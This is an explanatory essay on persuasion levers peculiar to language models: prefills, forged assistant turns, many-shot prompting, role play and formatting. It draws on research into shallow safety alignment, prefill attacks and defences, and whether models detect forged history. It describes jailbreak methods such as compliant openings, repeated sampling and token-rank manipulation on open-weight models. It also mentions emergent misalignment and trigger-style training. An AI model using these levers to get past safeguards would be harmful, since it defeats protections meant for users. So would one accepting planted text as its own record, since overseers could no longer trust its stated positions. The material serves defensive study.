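# Persuasion vulnerabilities peculiar to language models, with no human counterpart

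## What is happening when a language model answers as an assistant?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to hold conversations, in which the models state opinions, express values and refuse some requests. A user can sometimes argue a model out of a position, much as one person argues with another. People can also change a model's responses without arguing, by writing the first words of its answer, forging a record of what it said earlier, filling the input with hundreds of examples of a behaviour, giving it a role to play, or changing the labels and layout of the text. Most of these have no obvious equivalent among the ways people influence each other. Knowing what a model receives when somebody talks to it helps explain why these methods work.

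### One conversation, seen twice

Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, includes a short example chat in *Chat templates*, its guide for programmers. A user writes "Hi there!", the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!", and the user asks "Can I ask a question?" On the screen, these are three separate messages from two parties.

The model receives one continuous string. It begins with a marker for the start of a turn and the word "user", then the greeting, then a marker for the end of the turn. The same markers, with the word "assistant", enclose "Nice to meet you!", and a third pair encloses the question. The chat software ends the string with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model generates the text that follows. Hugging Face warns that if the software omits this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

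The software also cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ are the tokens already in the string (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds, and its probability is the product of two hundred conditional probabilities. Each of these depends on everything before it, so an early word affects the probabilities of all the later ones.

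The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so tokens that the model generated, the user typed or a programmer inserted all enter it in the same way.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, such as books, code, news and forum threads. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that around 2020, in the GPT-3 era, a model given "What is 1+1?" might respond with "What is 2+2?". That continuation makes sense if the document is a worksheet.

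Users could get a model that only predicted text to answer questions by writing the prompt as a script, with "User" before the question and "Assistant" before the space for the answer. This worked because the training text contained plenty of dialogue, in which an answer tends to follow a question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a more elaborate version from 2021, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. The network was still only predicting text, but the added conversations made a helpful answer the most likely continuation.

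Developers have since built on the trick with post-training and role tags. Post-training is a later phase in which they adjust the network to make the Assistant's turns helpful, accurate and harmless. Role tags came with ChatGPT in 2022, according to Ye and colleagues, when the typed labels became special markers that software inserts and ordinary users cannot type. Developers later added tags for tool output and for the model's private reasoning, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

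Role tags are a convention that varies between models. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different tags, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The tags also separate speakers less reliably than their designers intended, because models attribute text to a speaker partly by its style.

Even a heavily post-trained model depends on this formatting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat markers that open the Assistant's turn. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the request as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file, producing closing brackets and then the file's metadata.

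### The string as the only record

The network's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same for every conversation. Whatever a model has to go on about this particular conversation must therefore be in the string. In Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for developers who build on Claude, the company describes the service as stateless by default: the developer's program sends the full history again with every request. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes instead.)

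Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers, and need not have chosen an object at all. If the player gives up, reads the answer, and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. As a remedy, they mention having the model write down its choice where the player cannot see it, so that the object is part of the text from which the model generates its answers.

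Anyone who can change the string can thus change what the model treats as its own past. As Ye and colleagues write, "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality." Some edits are innocent, such as when ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Developers can also edit the string deliberately, using ordinary features. The *Model Spec* defines the assistant role as marking text sampled from the model, but it also allows developers to send assistant messages that the model never generated. OpenAI's technical reference page *Create a conversation* describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model", and Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier messages themselves.

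However, text can carry traces of whoever wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) presents evidence that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating their own text, while base models cannot. The paper's interpretation is that they recognise the Assistant's manner of writing. A model may therefore be able to flag a clumsy forgery, but it would have to judge from the text alone, because it has no separate memory of the conversation to check the text against.

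### The character and the model that writes it

If a model only continues text, it is not obvious whose opinions a user hears. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic published an answer in February 2026, called the persona selection model. They claim that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during the first phase of training, including real people, fictional people, and real and imagined AI systems. They say post-training then refines the model's picture of one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mainly deal with this character.

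The theory separates the Assistant from the model that writes the Assistant's lines. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he does not exist. When a chatbot says it values honesty, the value belongs primarily to the character, and whether the model has anything like values of its own is a separate question.

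Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, and Shanahan and colleagues took this up the following year. They compared a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the scene goes on. They were writing mostly about base models, and held that no one character is the model's true voice. The newer theory gives the Assistant a special position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as keeping the model's repertoire of characters but making one of them more likely to appear.

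The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, puts this in terms of probability. A base model has, in effect, many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y, and raises the weight of those hypotheses that predicted y. In the notation of Bayes's rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

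This picture is rough, and Marks and colleagues themselves think its strictest form goes beyond the evidence. But it matters for persuasion because it implies that training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the text of each new conversation keeps changing how probable each one is.

The theory explains some odd experimental results. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary coding requests can later express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This does not happen when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, and only what it implies about its author differs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the theory more cleanly by training models only on third-person stories about human characters. In one example, the helpful, friendly characters talk about crows when a certain trigger comes up, and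 the Assistant picks up the pattern, though no story mentions the Assistant. Such results make it hard to treat the Assistant as wholly separate from the other characters a model can write, though researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

### Levers

Here, a lever is anything in a model's input that changes its stated position or conduct without offering a reason for the change. Good arguments and new evidence are therefore not levers. Flattery and nagging are, but they also work on people. To count as peculiar to models, a lever must act through the record, the format or the quantity of text, and it must be impossible or pointless to try on a person. For example, nobody can write the first four words of a colleague's next sentence and have her finish it from there, and there would be little point in giving her the same question with different punctuation.

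Five families of lever come up again and again in the research:

- A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues.
- A fabricated turn is a complete earlier reply that carries the assistant's tag although the model never wrote it.
- Many-shot prompting fills the input with dozens or hundreds of example exchanges that show a behaviour.
- Role play and fiction give the model another character to write, which can draw it away from the default identity that *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, traces in the internal activity of several models.
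- Formatting levers change the tags, the layout or the style of the text and leave the substance of the request alone.

Role play least clearly meets the test of having no human counterpart, since people play parts too. Usage of the term "prefill attack" also varies. The test prompts in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) apply it to any inserted text that the model did not generate, which covers both of the first two families. The two families differ in availability. Anthropic still lets developers write earlier assistant turns, but it accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for newer ones.

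A persuasion technique that succeeds against a model's principles has exposed a fault by the developers' own standards. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in a conversation and gives assistant messages no authority. It adds that the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

### Two kinds of explanation

When a user makes a request that a model would normally refuse, but someone has already started the reply with "Sure, here's", the model will sometimes comply. Marks and colleagues explain that an Assistant who begins this way has evidently agreed to help, so the model writes the rest of that Assistant's answer. Another explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that in all kinds of text the words "Sure, here's" usually come before the thing being offered.

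The first is a character-level explanation and the second a prediction-level one. A little notation makes the difference exact. Write p for a possible version of the Assistant, and add up over all of them:

P(reply | context) = Σₚ P(p | context) × P(reply | p, context)

In a character-level explanation, the lever changes the first factor, which Assistant the context points to, while in a prediction-level explanation it changes the second factor in much the same way for every p.

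Some cases look easy to sort. In a multiple-choice example from Anthropic, the prefill ends with an open bracket where the letter of the answer should go, and Claude writes "C". It would be strange to say that the bracket changed the Assistant's personality. By contrast, *the persona selection model* treats hundreds of examples of compliance as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The "Sure, here's" case lies somewhere between these two, and the reply alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same words.

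The two explanations make different predictions. If the opening has changed which Assistant the model is writing, the change should also show up elsewhere, for instance in the answer to an unrelated question two turns later. If it has only made one continuation likelier, the effect should fade once that passage is finished. Training a steadier character would help in the first case, but might do little in the second, where the opening works whatever the character is like.

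## Why does a model carry on from an opening written for it?

Anthropic once documented prefilling under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". In its example, a developer ends the input with an unfinished assistant message, "Hello, my name is", and the service returns "Claude. How can I assist you today?" With a prefill, the input stops a few words into the assistant's turn, and the model generates the next token as usual.

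Many of the uses were mundane. In a later guide, Anthropic showed Claude extracting the name, size, price and colours of a smart-home gadget from a product description. Without a prefill, Claude put a friendly sentence before the data and an offer of help after it, which causes problems if another program has to read the output. When the developer supplied an opening brace, Claude wrote only the rest of the data record. In another example, Claude was playing Sherlock Holmes and, fifty turns into the conversation, had slipped into "As an AI assistant". A prefill with the detective's name in brackets brought the character back. Developers also used prefills to resume replies that had broken off and, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, to steer around unnecessary refusals.

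Prefills can get around refusals because models tend to refuse in their first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put 330 harmful requests to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The first words of a reply also often settle whether a model corrects a user who insists on a wrong date or goes along. A prefill replaces the opening words in which the model would have refused or disagreed. Researchers have mostly studied refusals, which are easier to score than changes of opinion.

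### The arithmetic of a supplied opening

Suppose that a model begins its answer to some request with a compliant phrase once in a thousand tries, and that after such a phrase it goes on to comply 95% of the time. Suppose also that it never complies after any other opening. Then:

P(complies) = P(compliant opening) × P(continues | compliant opening) = 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095

When the model writes its own opening, the chance that it complies is about 0.1%. If someone else writes a compliant opening for it, those words are certain to be in the string, and the chance of compliance rises to 95%. The chance increases about a thousandfold with no change to the network, because the model was always 95% likely to carry on from those words but hardly ever wrote them itself.

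Safety training can therefore make a model look very safe by lowering the first factor alone. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case. Write x for the request, h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer and h₍>1₎ for the rest. A model could have

P(h₁ | x) = 0 and P(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁) = 1

and it would never produce the harmful answer in ordinary use, although it would be certain to finish one that somebody else had started.

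Someone can also exploit this by making the same request again and again. With the made-up figures above, a thousand independent tries would give at least one compliant reply about 61% of the time. Qi and colleagues found that sampling repeatedly under varied settings drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of requests. In a third kind of attack, which they trace to the same weakness, a program searches for a string of characters that makes an affirmative opening more likely when added to the request.

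### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions to find out where safety training had changed the models. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed to write harmful answers to the 330 requests. Then they fed each answer to both models in a pair and compared their next-token probabilities at every position.

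Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At position k of an answer y to a request x, it is

D = Σ P_chat(t | x, y₍<k₎) × log [ P_chat(t | x, y₍<k₎) / P_base(t | x, y₍<k₎) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. For a rough sense of scale, imagine that only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives 99% to the one that starts a refusal and the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.14. If they give 90% and 88%, it is about 0.002.

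The divergence between the chat model's next-token predictions and the base model's was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. The later predictions were similar, as if safety training had hardly changed them. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Two further experiments support their interpretation. In the first, they prefilled the base models' replies with refusals. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A prefill can produce a refusal as easily as remove one, so safety training could achieve a great deal just by making a few stock phrases more likely.

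In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues tried to undo the safety training. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate rose to only 4.6%. Protecting five positions preserved most of the model's safety, which is hard to explain unless most of it was already in those positions.

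The shallowness comes from both parts of the training. In one, the model imitates example answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half a set of dangerous instructions and then declines. In the other, developers score replies that the model generated itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so the developers have nothing to penalise.

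### Training the later positions

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual. Otherwise it came after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k anywhere from 1 to 100, so the text can read unnaturally, with the refusal beginning in the middle of a sentence. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep the model from changing in other ways.

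| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful replies, original model | Harmful replies, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The retrained model was almost as helpful as before. It won 49.5% of comparisons on a standard helpfulness test, while the original won 51.8%. In the earlier arithmetic, the new examples lowered the second factor, which ordinary safety training had not changed. But the longest prefill in the table is 40 tokens, and the training covered up to 100, so these results do not show what happens with prefills longer than those covered in training.

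Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested longer prefills. They trained a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, cut its replies off at various points and gave the truncated replies to other models as prefills. At 500 tokens, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with Qi's kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, which is much better but still far from the figures in the table. Only fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut that version's refusals from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues regarded as a strong example of deep training, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

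Other researchers have since used training to extend the protection deeper into the reply, with uneven results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its training extended the protection considerably in a Llama model but very little in a Qwen3 model, and that the protection faded in both as the prefill got longer.

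The remedy also has a problem at shallow depths. Suppose a retrained model, a few tokens into a harmful answer, gives a 97% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 0.1% to one that continues the answer. Ordinary sampling will almost always produce the refusal. But the other token may still be among the twenty most likely, and a person who controls the sampling can pick it, then pick a similar one at the next step. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used this method to extract harmful content from models that had received Qi's kind of training, which had made the unwanted continuations improbable but left them near the top of the list.

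The paper proposes that training should push such tokens down the ranking as well as reduce their probability. Its method does this indirectly, by training the network to rely less on the harmful prefill when it computes what comes next. Across three models, this improved results under the new attack by a factor of up to 4.7 on a standard harmfulness scale. Choosing tokens by hand goes beyond a lever as defined here, because it interferes with the sampling as well as the input. It is still a realistic threat for open-weight models, since people who download a model can sample from it however they like. Plain prefilling also still works on these models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the largest study so far, tried more than twenty strategies and found prefilling consistently effective against every major current open-weight model.

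### Putting the marker back

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which requires no training. The software pauses the model at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and copies the string. It adds the marker that normally opens an assistant turn to the end of the copy and has the model continue from there for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

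With this check, Zhang and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after prefills of 500 tokens. After prefills of the same length, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of requests, depending on the set. The method worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, as expected, because it can only bring out refusals that the model is already disposed to give.

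A second version of the check works without the model writing anything. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the network's internal activity at the reinserted marker and judge whether the reply so far was harmful. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on every model family they examined. The same kind of classifier did much worse when reading the activity at the last ordinary word of the reply. Used as a safeguard, the classifier at the marker stopped nearly all harmful continuations at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, including those from the DeepSeek model. The network's activity evidently contained the information needed to recognise the text as harmful, but the network did not use it during ordinary continuation.

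Neither version protects a model that runs on an attacker's own computer, since the attacker can leave the check out. The classifier also needs access to the network's internals. Companies such as Anthropic do not offer outsiders that access, so for Claude, outsiders can use only the written refusals.

### A decision, or a gap in the training?

On the character-level explanation given earlier, a compliant opening shows that the Assistant has decided to help. These results make the prediction-level explanation more specific. On this view, the network tends to continue a text as it began, and safety training overrode that tendency only at the start of a turn, where it had examples, and left later positions much as they were.

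The recovery result counts against a strong form of the first reading. If 500 tokens of harmful advice had led the model to treat the Assistant as a thoroughly compliant character, a new marker should have led to more compliance, but Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always refused. The result is consistent with a weaker form, in which the opening shows only what the Assistant has decided for the current turn. The marker begins a new turn, so the Assistant can decide again with the harmful text still in context.

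Recovery is roughly what one would expect under the second reading. The developers trained refusals at the position just after that marker, so putting the marker back returns the model to a position that training covered. In training, however, the marker would ordinarily have followed a user's request, whereas here it follows half of a harmful reply. The network must have learned something general enough to apply in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart at the marker as the reply got longer.

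The protection from Qi's remedy weakens at depths beyond the positions that its training examples reached. A gap in the training would explain this, but so would the other reading, because a longer harmful prefill is stronger evidence that the Assistant has decided to comply.

*ShallowDefend* reports a more telling test, in which the model's reply began with an explicit decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful answer. In models without the extra training, a handful of these tokens cancelled most of the protection that the stated decision had given. If the model were mainly inferring what the Assistant had decided, the explicit refusal should have counted for more. That explanation could still hold if starting to help shows that the Assistant didn't mean its refusal, but it is becoming less convincing.

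Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internals of several small open models to find out why. Prefilling the reply with "Sure, here is" cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The model's internal assessment marked the requests as clearly harmful, and the prefill could not have changed that assessment because the network computes it before reaching the prefill. The failure must therefore have occurred in the reply.

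Kwon then intervened at different points in the reply. Strengthening the internal signal for harm throughout the first half, which included the prefill, brought refusals back to 42%, but doing so in the second half brought them back to only 6%, even at double strength. Copying in the model's internal state from an occasion when it had refused restored refusals in 74% of cases. This resembles what Qi and colleagues had found without examining a model's internals, although the sensitive part of the reply is longer than the first token or two.

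The most direct evidence on the two readings comes from an experiment on a base model, which had no safety training for the prefill to defeat. Such a model computes each token by drawing on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. When Kwon blocked the attention that the early part of the reply paid to the prefill, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The base model therefore depended on the opening in the same way as the chat model. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly through ordinary continuation, and that a small part of its effect is specific to safety-trained models.

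This rules out the idea that a prefill works mainly by switching off a special safety mechanism. It does not quite rule out the idea that the model infers a character from the opening, because a base model can also infer from a text what sort of person is writing it. The evidence comes from small models, and the larger of the two base models has 7 billion parameters. For models of that size, a gap in the training seems the better explanation of most of the effect. The question is more open for a model like Claude, and some newer models can detect that they did not write an opening.

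### The withdrawal of prefilling from Claude

Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for that day say only that the model does not support them.

Anthropic has given two explanations for dropping prefilling. Its developer guide says that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the results of its safety tests, calls the feature "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The two explanations are compatible, since a feature is easier to drop when few customers need it and attackers find it useful. There may also have been a technical reason, although Anthropic does not cite it. Prefilling never worked with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons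 before it answers, and developers can no longer turn thinking off on several of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic suggests replacements for each of the old uses. Developers who want data in a fixed format can use a feature that holds Claude's output to a specified structure. To avoid unnecessary refusals, it says, a clear request should now be enough. To resume an interrupted reply, developers can quote the end of it in a user message and ask Claude to carry on. Claude may see nearly the same text as before, but the text is now part of a user's message about an earlier reply, and Claude can still object because it begins its own turn from the start.

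As of early December 2026, the restriction is still in place. It reached Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, fast models, in October, when the company warned that prefills that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 could return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. The number of models that still accept prefills is shrinking. Anthropic had scheduled one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for retirement on 30 November.

The change blocks one way of inserting text into the string, but it doesn't alter how a model would continue from text inserted another way. Developers can still present Claude with a false history in which it has already cooperated. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

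## Can a model tell when its own earlier words have been forged?

A model whose history contains a fabricated turn responds in a new turn, so it can disagree with the forged one. The forgery can influence the model only if the model gives some weight to what it appears to have said before.

### The pull of an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much weight a model gives its own earlier answer by sometimes hiding that answer from it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt repeated the exchange and added advice from a fictitious language model, along with its stated accuracy rate. This prompt showed Gemma's first answer half the time and replaced it with "xx" the other half. Gemma then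 gave a final answer.

The text of the conversation is the model's only record of it, so replacing the answer with "xx" removes that answer completely. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they would remember what they had said.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained nothing Gemma could not have worked out again.

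Someone who can edit the record doesn't need to forge anything to sway a model. Deleting Gemma's earlier answer more than doubled the rate at which it gave in to contrary advice. With the answer hidden, such advice also moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes's rule would justify, given the adviser's stated accuracy.

Seeing the first answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the prompt labelled the answer as Gemma's own. In a further experiment, the prompt attributed the answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed it in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. A version of the study that Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 reports the same biases across several models, in both reasoning and factual tasks.

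Researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the forged answer in 74.5% of trials, but changed its real answer in only 8.8%. It was evidently rereading the question and not just copying the answer attributed to it. Even so, it kept the false answer about a quarter of the time on a question it found trivial. The adviser may partly explain this, since the average includes trials in which it gave an opinion.

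### Forging a preference

Unlike a question about even numbers, many of the positions that people try to shift have no right answer that the model can check. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 by a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, tested forgeries on matters of taste.

The researchers deliberately chose trivial subjects, because a model that disavows a forged statement about wanting to seize power may be reacting to the content without noticing that somebody else wrote it. They had GPT-5 write thousands of harmless either-or questions and removed duplicates, leaving 1,527. They then asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions passed. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

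In one question, researchers asked Opus 4.5 to choose between indie games and blockbusters. Without any planted text, it chose indie games. The researchers then planted text favouring blockbusters in three different places.

In one version, the researchers forged the model's reasoning. Claude's interface does not let outsiders write its private reasoning, so they put an imitation in the visible reply, after a thinking tag. The imitation praised the scale and polish of blockbuster games. Opus continued the praise, then wrote "Actually though, wait", mentioned some smaller titles and chose indie games.

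In another, they wrote about the first twenty-five words of the answer, which said that indie titles could not match blockbusters. Opus finished the paragraph praising blockbusters, then added below a dividing line that its own view leaned toward indie games.

In the last version, the history included a fabricated turn in which Opus chose blockbusters and gave its reasons. The user then accepted this choice and asked for one final answer. Opus replied, "Honestly? Indie games," and defended the choice without mentioning that it seemed to have just said the opposite.

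Opus returned to its usual preference in all three examples but never suggested that someone else had written the text. The study therefore scores resistance (the model's final position moves away from the one in the planted text) separately from detection (the model says the text is not its own). To measure detection, the researchers told the model afterwards that some of its earlier text might have been inserted, and had it answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

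| What the researchers planted | Opus 4.5 detected it | Detected it but had followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Fabricated turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

These figures are for text that argued against the model's preference. Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had really written, so its accusations were reliable, but it missed most of the forgeries. The paper often reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of forgeries caught and the share of genuine text accepted, so that guessing scores 50%. For altered reasoning, Opus scored

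(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

Its resistance to altered reasoning was 48.6%, so it went along with the planted argument slightly more often than not.

Other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89% of the altered reasoning but also raised a few false alarms elsewhere. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected anything.

Opus did much better with help, detecting 95% of the altered reasoning under the most favourable prompting. But when it had room to explain its answers, 97% of its explanations for these cases cited the odd format, mainly the visible thinking tag, which Opus rarely writes in response to a casual question. The tag was there because of the workaround for Claude's interface, so the 95% probably overstates how well Opus would detect forgeries without such a trace. Fabricated turns have no tag, and better prompts raised its balanced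 accuracy on those from near chance to only about 70%.

### Why noticing and resisting come apart

Judging by the table, whether a model detects a forgery has little to do with whether it resists it. When the researchers supplied the opening of an answer, Opus often followed it and then, when asked, said that the text was not its own. When they fabricated a turn, it more often returned to its own preference and then claimed to have written everything. Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

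To find out what detection and resistance each depend on, the researchers had other models reword the planted text while keeping its position and arguments. For Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 but made no clear difference to resistance. They also compared text that argued against the model's preference with text that argued for it. Opposing text multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. So in the Claude models, detection depended mostly on the text's style, and resistance mostly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

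The figure of 32 is less impressive than it looks, because much of the gap follows from how the study defines resistance. When the planted text agrees with the model, the model counts as resisting only if it goes against its own stable preference, which it is unlikely to do. Still, the result suggests that resistance is often just the model's ordinary preference returning. Two other findings support this. Resistance rose steeply with how consistently Opus had answered a question beforehand, while detection stayed flat. On weightier questions, about ethics and whether an AI should seek power, resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while balanced detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

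When Opus did comment on a forged answer, it tended to accept responsibility for it. In one forged turn, Opus appeared to say that waking a niece for school was immoral. When asked again, Opus said that waking her was fine and that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree". It had invented a reason for an answer it never gave, much as people do in choice blindness experiments.

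Claude detects forgeries by their style, so a forger can defeat detection by copying Claude's style. The researchers had Opus write the forgeries, giving it five of its genuine answers as examples to imitate. Detection fell from about 35% to 6% for altered reasoning, and to zero for supplied openings and fabricated turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

A more extreme test used planted text rewritten in pirate dialect, in all capitals, and in a cutesy internet style with stutters and misspellings. Opus 4.5 caught around 90% of each. Gemma 3 27B, which had seemed unable to detect anything, caught 95.7% of the cutesy text but only 1.0% of the capitals. DeepSeek V3 accepted every line of pirate dialect as its own. A low score on the main test may therefore simply mean that the forgery was not strange enough for that model to notice, though hardly anything was strange enough for DeepSeek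 to notice.

Opus's resistance also rose when the instructions at the start of the conversation warned that someone might have inserted text, by between 17 and 45 percentage points depending on the kind of tampering. But false alarms increased too. When nothing had been forged, Opus moved away from its own earlier answer in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning.

### More certain when reading its own words

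These experiments only record what models write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in the probabilities themselves. Their main measure is entropy, which describes how spread out a model's prediction of the next token is:

H = −Σ p(t) × log p(t)

The sum runs over every possible next token t. Entropy is near zero when the model is nearly sure what comes next. With only two possible tokens, for example, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if the model gives each token 50%, and 0.06 nats if it gives one of them 99%.

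Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 when it processed its own replies and 1.74 when it processed ordinary web text. Chat replies also differ from web text in other ways, so G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same twenty questions and measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Researchers call text that a model produced itself on-policy and text from any other source off-policy.

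The effect seems to come from post-training, because the base version of Llama showed almost no difference between the chat version's answers and those of other models. The effect also grows with model size, from essentially zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion.

OLMo-3's developers released copies of the 32-billion-parameter model from each stage of training, so researchers could follow the change step by step. The base model did not distinguish its own text from that of others. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' text when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, but higher when it appeared in a user's turn or without any chat format. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs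 of better and worse answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text in all three settings. A last stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, widened the gap further.

G. and Lindsey were surprised that the first two of these stages were enough, because neither requires training the model on text it has just generated. The model evidently does not need practice at reading its own output for the effect to appear.

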